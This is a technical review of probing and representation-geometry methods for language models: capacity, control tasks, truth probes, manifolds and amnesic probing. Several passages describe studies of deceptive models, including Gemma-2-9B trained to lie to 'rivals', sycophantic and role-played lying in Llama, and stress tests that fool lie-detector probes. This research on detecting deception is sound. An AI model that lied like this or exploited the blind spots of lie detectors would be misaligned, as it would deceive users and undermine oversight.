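| Instruction | Higher than with up to five examples | Higher than the control | Close to the control |
| Up to five examples | Lower than with the instruction | Higher than with the instruction | Higher than the control |
| More than five examples | Higher than with the instruction | Higher than with the instruction | Higher than the control |
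| Soft prompt | Higher than with examples | Between the instruction and examples | Close to the control |

Ranking the prompts by accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by capacity. This is clearest in repeated runs with five examples, where accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, but capacity at the final layer hardly changed. Capacity also changed across the layers in nearly the same way in the worst runs as in the best, and even in the worst runs it was well above its level with the instruction.

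*The Geometry of Prompting* explains this by readout alignment, which is how well the model's own readout matches the directions that best separate the classes. Some choices of examples would leave the categories well separated but positioned where the readout scores the wrong token highest. This is possible because capacity does not depend on the readout. Rotating all the final vectors together would leave capacity unchanged but change the scores that the fixed readout produces.

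The explanation is plausible, but the study infers poor alignment from high capacity and low accuracy rather than measuring it directly. It also counted an answer as correct only if the first token of the right category scored highest in the entire vocabulary, so a model that wrote "happy" instead of "Joy" would get no credit. Random guessing among five balanced categories would give an accuracy of 0.2, so in runs below 0.1 the model must often have favoured other tokens or consistently chosen wrong categories. Comparing only the scores of the five category tokens would help distinguish these failures.

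A more direct test of alignment, which the researchers propose for future work, would be to train a linear classifier on the last-token vectors and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the classifier did equally well in the best and worst runs, the readout would be the bottleneck. Capacity can't replace this test because it doesn't measure how well the best classifier would do.

The researchers also changed the category names in the examples. When they swapped the names consistently, so that joyful sentences had the label "Anger", accuracy was low whether measured against the new names or the old ones, but last-token capacity was similar to that with the correct names. Capacity depends on which sentences belong together, not on what each group is called. The model could therefore keep the five sentiments apart without learning which word to produce for each. When the researchers replaced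 the names with letters, last-token capacity was much lower, so poor alignment cannot fully explain the lower accuracy in that case.

### What happens to labels that the prompt does not ask for

With three label sets, the researchers could prompt for one task and measure capacity for another. Examples labelled by topic also raised the capacity of the sentence vectors for sentiment, though by less than examples labelled by sentiment. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing similar sentences, whatever their labels. Altering the category names made little difference to the sentence vectors, which supports this interpretation.

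In the last-token vectors, more examples of an unrelated task raised capacity in the earlier layers and lowered it in the later ones, while more examples of the matching task raised it from about layer 12 to the end. Soft prompts reduced capacity for unrelated labels even more strongly. *The Geometry of Prompting* interprets this as a trade-off in which the model loses features irrelevant to the task as it computes its answer.

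The final vector only has to produce the right token, so sentiment need not stay easy to separate when the prompt asks for the topic. But the later layers may only have stretched the differences between topics, so a fall in capacity does not show that the model has discarded the sentiment. The dimension of the individual clouds fell for both matching and unrelated tasks, so it does not explain why capacity moved in opposite directions. The correlations between each cloud's centre and its directions of spread followed the change in capacity more closely, which suggests that the clouds' positions and orientations changed, whether or not any information about sentiment was lost.

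## When does high probe accuracy say little about the representation?

By Cover's count, a hyperplane can produce any labelling of points in general position if there are no more points than dimensions. For example, Chun and colleagues studied reasoning with 256 logical expressions, each represented by one model vector with several thousand dimensions. A linear probe could fit any labels for these vectors perfectly, even random ones. A perfect fit to the training examples therefore shows nothing about the representation, and the researcher has to test the probe on held-out vectors.

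Held-out accuracy is also noisy in small samples. Suppose we train a probe on 205 of the 256 vectors and test it on the other 51. With coin-toss labels, its accuracy will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If we repeat this at 32 layers and report the highest accuracy, we should expect around 64%, assuming the layers' errors are independent.

High accuracy on a large held-out set shows that the vectors predict the label, but they may do so only because they identify the word or because the label correlates with something else in the text.

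### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They trained probes to assign 45 part-of-speech tags from the vectors of ELMo, a pre-BERT language model with two recurrent layers. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, as Bondielli and colleagues later did. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

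selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes at the time, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding each word's grammatical parent, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a random version.

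A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, since that layer is closer to the word embeddings.

This doesn't show which layer represents parts of speech better. If a layer lost information about which word it was processing, accuracy on the random tags would fall and selectivity would rise, even if the layer represented parts of speech no better. Visible words in BERT are harder to separate in deeper layers, so selectivity could rise for this reason alone.

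*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its own probe, which prompts the model for labels, reached 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because the random tag depends only on the word, which the vectors encode, so the representation also contributes to the control score.

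### Random encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with encoders that had random, untrained weights. The random encoders all started from pretrained word embeddings. The simplest multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results, and the others passed the embeddings through random recurrent networks. A linear classifier then used the sentence vectors to do each task.

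Over ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, though it used older word embeddings, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. A separate set of probing tasks gives a better idea of where training helped:

| Task (accuracy in %) | Random matrix | Best random recurrent network | InferSent | SkipThought |
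|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.1 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Random encoders do well on probing tasks when single words reveal the answer, and training helps more when the answer depends on word order. A probe finds tense in InferSent's vectors with 86.8% accuracy, but this is almost no evidence of what InferSent learned, because a probe does nearly as well on vectors from a random matrix.

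In both studies, the probes relied on real information in the vectors, much of it about which words were present. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag, while Wieting and Kiela used real labels and trained word embeddings. Chun and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that linear probes can succeed on random tasks by exploiting high dimensionality or the model's architecture, but the studies support a narrower claim. High dimensionality lets a probe fit its training set perfectly, but it can't by itself produce high accuracy on new examples whose labels were assigned by coin toss.

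### Controls in recent studies

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every input had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new inputs, and selectivity would be accuracy minus a constant. The control is informative when its labels depend on a feature that the probe might use, such as the word in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

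*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to written reasoning. Its probes predict whether a model will recover the right answer when researchers patch in a state from a chain of reasoning. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any link between a label and its individual state.

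The study scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

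*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffled labels between whole sequences. In a task that tracks whether a running count is odd or even, real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This rules out a probe that uses only position, but not one that uses another property of the sequence that correlates with the label.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces random labels with a baseline from the input text. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as short strings of letters or words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is then

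(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes, including some that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's vectors. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but the floor was already 92% to 98% because the conversations had been written to reveal the attributes. These accuracies therefore can't show whether the model represents its users' attributes.

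The floor depends on which text features the researcher chooses, and a richer set could raise it. Garg also had to assume a ceiling of 1 for most of the published probes, so their normalised scores are approximate.

### How training-set size reversed a trend in BERT

The number of training examples also affects a probe's accuracy and can reverse its trend across layers. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to separate each part-of-speech tag from all the others at visible positions in BERT. Accuracy rose across the layers when they trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, in agreement with an earlier probing study, but fell when they trained on 10% and tested on 90%. At masked positions, accuracy rose with either split.

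"Accuracy" here means the share of a tag's own vectors that its classifier accepts, so wrongly accepting vectors of other tags doesn't lower it. Mamou and colleagues also measured each vector's distance from the boundary, relative to the distance between the class centres. At visible positions, the typical vector moved closer to the boundary in later layers with both splits. With the larger training set, more vectors ended up on the correct side even though their typical distance from the boundary shrank.

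Mamou and colleagues propose that capacity falls while probe accuracy rises because two changes happen at once. The vectors become more entangled across all words, which lowers capacity, while the vectors for uses of the same word as different parts of speech move apart, which raises probe accuracy. They base this mainly on plots of the vectors, and the test on ambiguous words supports the second change.

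We can extend this explanation to cover why the size of the training set matters. At the embedding layer, one labelled example of "the" is enough to classify every other occurrence, but more examples don't help with an ambiguous word such as "light". For semantic tags, which Mamou and colleagues also studied, always choosing a word's most frequent tag is right only 77% of the time. Later layers use context to separate the different uses of a word, so the best possible accuracy is higher. Each word's cloud is also larger there, so a probe needs more examples to find a good boundary.

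A simple model shows how this can reverse a trend. Suppose two classes have centres at distance μ on either side of the origin, and each spreads with a standard deviation of 1 in N directions. If we take the difference between the class averages of n training examples as the probe's direction, its accuracy on new examples is approximately

Φ(μ² / √(μ² + N/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The term N/n is the error from estimating the direction with limited data. Let the early layer have μ = 1.5 and N = 10, and the late layer μ = 2 and N = 500:

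| Training examples | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 91% |
| 800 | 93% | 97% |

The early layer looks better with 100 examples, but the late layer looks better with 800. The early layer would have higher capacity in both cases, because its clouds are smaller relative to their distance from the origin and spread in fewer directions.

On this account, the 80/20 split comes closer to measuring how well a hyperplane can identify the tag with many labels, and the 10/90 split measures how well it can do so with few. Capacity concerns random groupings of the tags and tends to fall as the clouds grow. All three results can be correct, so anyone who claims that BERT's later layers represent parts of speech "better" has to specify the measure.

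### When a probe learns a correlate of truth

A larger training set doesn't help if the label always coincides with something else. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the false answer on every test trial.

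On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one. On rival trials, where the two are opposites, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same rival vectors. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth when it lied.

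The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Still, a linear probe could clearly recover the bit. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Perfect accuracy on held-out examples of one kind is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will perform on another kind.

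Transfer tests look for this problem by training on one dataset and testing on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Two further datasets tested different kinds of lying:

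- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science or maths question without any context. It then saw the question again from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies.

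Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. The probes trained on the five kinds of statement also transferred well to one another's datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is below chance. Its training labels may partly explain this, since a probe that partly detects factual truth would learn from them to classify true statements as lies.

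The model may still have a general truth direction despite these failures. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it performed about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that the model has some truth directions that are more general than others, and that a probe trained on one dataset can pick up a mixture of them. But the joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset, so we can't infer from this result how well it would do on a new kind of lie.

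Other tests differ on how common transfer failures are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that performance dropped substantially in most transfers between seven datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested transfer to negated statements, probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Garg found that published probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the text-based floor was at chance. The last two results suggest that at least some truth probes detect more than wording, but other correlates may remain when the topic or language changes.

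von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested three such correlates directly. They built one dataset in which the false answer was more likely than the true one, another in which a character the model was playing held a false belief, and a third in which the false answer obeyed an instruction that the true answer broke. In the third, for example, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". All eight earlier probes for truth, deception or lying failed at least one of the three tests.

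### What other measures can fix

Capacity avoids the choices involved in training a probe, but it does not distinguish a label from its correlates.

In Jayabahu's game, for example, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels on ally trials, so they have the same capacity at every layer. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Switching all the labels reverses every signed vector, which reflects the cone through the origin without changing its size, so the critical dimension N* and the capacity stay the same. The two labels could have different capacities only in a sample with both kinds of trial.

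Word identity can also raise capacity, so capacity measurements need the same controls as probes. Mamou and colleagues found that even in BERT with random weights, visible words at the embedding layer had a capacity above the baseline for meaningless labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) still uses a probe but also measures how much effort it takes to learn the label. In its imagined setup, two people have the same vectors, and one has to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, they train a probe on the labels already sent and use its predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With two equally common classes, a label takes 1 bit if the probe makes an uninformed guess and about 0.15 bits if the probe predicts it correctly with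 90% confidence.

The total description length reflects performance with few examples as well as many, so it combines what the two BERT splits measured separately. The paper also argues that its results don't require careful tuning of the probe. But the ranking of two layers can still depend on the amount of data. In the simple model above, the early layer would need fewer bits to encode the first labels and the late layer would need fewer bits for later ones, so either layer could have the smaller total. A correlate that always matches the true label would also have the same description length as that label.

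Testing a probe on new data can reveal that it relies on a correlate of the label, but only if the new data separate the two. Von Klinski and colleagues developed a probe that passes all three of their tests, partly by including training examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This makes instruction-following a less likely explanation for the probe's success, but it could still rely on a correlate that none of the tests varied.

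## What structure does a test for flat boundaries miss?

Suppose we place 22 points in six dimensions, either at random or in order along a curve. If the points are in general position, Cover's formula gives the same result for both arrangements, which is that a hyperplane with a free threshold can produce 164,320 of the roughly 4.2 million possible two-class labelings.

The order of points along a curve affects which dichotomies are separable. If the curve consists of the points (z, z², …, z⁶), the hyperplane equation w·x = b is a polynomial equation in z of degree at most six, so the hyperplane can cross the curve at most six times. The separable dichotomies are therefore exactly those in which the class label changes at most six times as z increases. A random scatter generally follows no such rule. Manifold capacity reflects only the share of random dichotomies that are separable, so it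 cannot distinguish the curve from the scatter.

### Why capacity suits categories better than quantities

A hyperplane can cross a straight line only once, so 22 dependency depths arranged in perfect order along a line would have a low capacity. An average over random groupings is a fair summary for 80 words, because there is little reason to prefer one grouping over another. For a quantity, however, most groupings of its values are useless. We might want to know whether a depth is above 10, or what the depth is, but hardly ever whether it is one of 3, 8 and 15.

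*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* develops a capacity for quantities. Each of P clouds has a number y as its label, and one weighted sum has to come within a tolerance ε of that number at every point of the cloud:

|w·x − y| ≤ ε

Regression capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a suitable w exists. For a finite dataset, it is P divided by a critical dimension, as in the later classification theory, except that the random dimensions must allow a fit rather than a separation.

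Under this definition, capacity is higher when the vectors are ordered by depth. Suppose the vector for a word at depth y is y times some fixed vector. A random projection onto a single dimension turns it into y times a fixed number, and dividing by that number recovers y. One dimension is enough for all 22 depths, so the regression capacity is 22.

For random points with random labels and zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, because N weights can solve N independent equations. The classification capacity is 2, because putting a point on the correct side of a boundary is easier than giving it an exact value. Capacity rises as the tolerance grows relative to the spread of the labels. For spherical clouds, it falls as their radius or dimension grows, because w has to keep the whole cloud within the tolerance. Correlations between the clouds change their effective radius, as in the classification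 theory of Wakhloo and colleagues.

The researchers checked these formulas on artificial points and spheres, then applied the method to recordings from macaques looking at pictures of objects. They divided each object's size, horizontal position and vertical position into five ranges, with 15 images per range. Regression capacity for all three quantities rose from raw pixels to V4, an intermediate visual area, and rose again from V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. The researchers did not test any language models.

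### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of tokens with no stated lengths. A linear probe on the vectors after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

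The researchers found that the model stores the count along a curve, rather than the straight line we might infer. They first used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten features active for overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35–55 and 45–65. They then averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the first three directions the averages formed a twisting path similar to a helix.

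A linear probe can do well on a helix because position along the axis increases with the count, just as height increases as someone climbs a spiral staircase. The probe misses the rotation around that axis. Its R² of 0.985 is high, but if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, enough to put many line breaks in the wrong place. A classifier with a separate category for each count also had a typical error of 5, so much of the error may come from noise in the vectors rather than from the probe's linearity.

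The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two positions by applying a linear map to each vector and taking the dot product of the results. If both quantities lay on a single straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count × width, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line of text. If they lay on a circle at angles a and b, the dot product would be proportional to cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles match. Rotating one of the two vectors moves the peak to a chosen offset between the angles.

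Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, that work in roughly this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's linear maps, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. Several heads had different offsets between count and width, so together they distinguished distances from the end of the line that one head would confuse.

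The curve also helps to separate neighbouring counts while keeping their vectors similar in length. To fit 150 well-separated values on a line, the model would need some very long vectors, and normalisation would undo much of that length.

Two interventions suggest that this six-dimensional space affects the model's output. Removing it at one early layer increased prediction error mainly where the next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

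### Two meanings of "manifold"

In capacity theory, each count would have its own manifold, the cloud of vectors from all the tokens at that count. Gurnee and colleagues use the word for the single curve that runs through the centres of all 150 clouds. Manifold radius and dimension describe the size and shape of a cloud, while the curve describes how the centres are arranged. A one-dimensional curve can therefore run through clouds that each have a manifold dimension of 20. (A third use comes from Mabrok, who treats all the vectors that a layer can produce as lying on one smooth surface.)

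Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe the curve formally. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years on a timeline or hues around a colour wheel. Their main hypothesis is that there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between these values and directions in the model's space. Under this hypothesis, an interval of values gives a curve, a circle of values gives a loop, and seven separate values give only seven separate points.

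They tested this on vectors from existing models, without any interventions. Colours and dates formed bent loops in an OpenAI text-embedding model. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century formed a curve in almost perfect order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

The years were unevenly spaced along the curve. Distances along it had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), a much better fit than with differences in years. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, so the exact formula needs testing on other models. If the years lay on a straight line, a test of separability would miss the uneven spacing entirely, because stretching some gaps changes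 neither the order of the points nor which groups a threshold can separate.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and plotted the part of the model's vectors that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order.

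If the seven days of the week are placed in order around a circle, a line can separate 44 of their 128 possible subsets from the remaining days. It can separate the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The count is also 44 for any other seven points in a plane, as long as no three lie on a line, so counting separable subsets cannot show that the days form a circle.

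A linear regression can also make the circle look like a poor representation of the day. If the days are evenly spaced and numbered 1 to 7, the best linear readout of the number has an R² of only about 0.66, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between neighbouring points. If the labels are instead the cosine and sine of each day's angle, two linear readouts recover them exactly. Regression capacity has the same limitation because it uses one number per cloud.

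To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the starting day's vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector. When they moved the vector to other points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

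A circle alone is weaker evidence, though. GPT-2 also had a circle for the days of the week but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, and random guessing would solve 7. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using it for the computation, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

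Representing the seven days of the week as a smooth ring suggests that the points between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. A classifier trained on the names of the days can't distinguish a filled ring from seven isolated clusters, because its training data would be the same in both cases.

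Gupta and colleagues tested the space between the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B, with further experiments in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the day's vector at layer 2 around the ring at a constant speed. The later layers' response changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, more like a series of steps than a smooth rotation. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. An earlier study found that the output changed smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the study intervening close to the last layer, where little computation remains to produce steps.

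They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3° around the ring, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather had effects of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the time-related direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.
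- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the vector towards the centre along one day's spoke, rather than around the ring.
- **Ordinary text.** Vectors for the same day were widely scattered across web excerpts, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

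A set of labelled clouds therefore seems to describe weekdays better than a continuous curve does. The sensitivity results are the weaker part of this evidence, because the scores of the weekday tokens account for some of the pattern and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model normally occupies. Weekdays are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

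### Labels that combine two features

A label can be hard to read linearly because it combines two features that are each easy to read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied a small GPT model trained on game records from Othello, a two-player board game with black and white discs. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% in a middle layer.

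The two kinds of label are related through whose turn it is. Let a be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise, and let m be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when a × m = +1, so the black points (a, m) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so their convex hulls overlap and no line can separate black from white. A few ReLU units could still compute the colour from a and m, much as two of them separated the three points on a line.

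On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, and on white's turns they are opposites, so colour probes trained separately on each player's turns should do about as well as the "mine" probe. If a test confirmed this, the poor result for colour would come from pooling the turns rather than from missing information.

Some combinations of variables are easier to separate with a hyperplane. To decide whether the next word fits on a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the number of characters remaining, i, with the length of the word, j. The word fits when i − j is at least 0, and a hyperplane can separate the words that fit from those that don't if i and j lie along separate directions. If the model added both numbers along the same direction, 5 characters remaining with a 3-letter word would look the same as 3 remaining with a 5-letter word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the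 two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces late in the model. A hyperplane fitted to average vectors predicted line breaks on real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers justify linear methods by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their vectors. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They adopt a distinction from Smith (2024) between two versions:

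- **Strong:** all the features that a network uses are linear directions.
- **Weak:** some of them are.

The weekday circle contradicts the strong version if each feature must have a single direction. The weak version covers only some features, so it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also distinguish formation, meaning that a linear map can recover the feature from the model's vectors, from use, meaning that the model relies on that representation to produce its output. Researchers often conflate the two.

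Separability is evidence only about whether the network forms a feature. Both of Smith's versions concern features that the network uses, so a separating hyperplane alone cannot confirm either.

Whether the circle is an exception depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample, but their definition of formation allows a label to have several components, and a linear map can recover both the cosine and the sine of the day's angle. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

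### The case for linear tests

The strongest reason to use linear tests is that the readout and every layer take in their input through linear maps. Attention then multiplies the results from two positions, so a hyperplane in one position's space can miss a comparison, such as character count against line width, even though each side of the comparison starts with a linear map.

Modell and colleagues suggest that models may represent quantities along curves because later layers read them linearly. If a model stores a value z along a single direction, a weighted sum can return only z, scaled and shifted. Storing z, z² and z³ along separate directions lets a weighted sum return any cubic function of z, such as one that is high only in a certain range. On this account, a probe misses the curve only because the researcher trained it to predict a single function of z.

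In the Othello case, a more flexible probe that could multiply a by m might have scored well on black and white discs, and the researchers would then have had less reason to try other labels. The linear probe's failure was informative because the probe was too simple to combine the two features itself.

Choosing labels for a probe is harder when researchers don't know which quantities the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues first trained one-dimensional linear probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and made little progress, partly because they had not yet separated the character count from the line width. They identified the two quantities only after examining a crosscoder's features, which they had found without choosing labels in advance.

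## Does a model use the information that a hyperplane can read out?

As GPT-2's circle of weekdays showed, a clear structure in a model's vectors need not help it answer. Three claims about a label and a direction need separate evidence:

- The label is decodable: a hyperplane predicts it on new vectors.
- The direction is effective: changing the vectors along it changes the output.
- The direction is used: in ordinary, unedited runs, the label affects the output through it.

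Suppose a layer's vectors have three coordinates. The first, a, is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The second, b, is +1 for past tense and −1 for present tense. The third, c, is 0 for every real text. The later layers compute

score = 0×a + 2×b + 5×c

A hyperplane separates singular from plural perfectly, but changing a cannot affect the score because a has zero weight. Setting c to 1 adds 5 to the score, which outweighs any effect of b. The direction of c is therefore effective, but the model never uses it. Only b meets all three conditions. To check this, we can change the text from present to past while holding b at −1. The score stays at −2 instead of rising to 2, so b carried the whole effect of tense.

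### Encoding what the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a control version, all the main verbs in the training data were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on separate sentences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

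| Encoder | Starting word embeddings | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses in training | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word embeddings | Pretrained | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, average state | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Sum of word embeddings | Random | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, average state | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

A probe could detect tense about as well when the encoder had no use for it. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained embeddings, but the probe still did better than chance on encoders that started from random embeddings.

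In a second experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that spare capacity in the vectors allows irrelevant information to remain.

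These probes had a hidden layer, so the results concern decodability in general rather than linear separability. The design is also hard to repeat on a language model, because tense and most other properties of text help predict some later word.

### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's final vectors and measuring how well the model could still predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label by more than about one point. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

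With the word visible, BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
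| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
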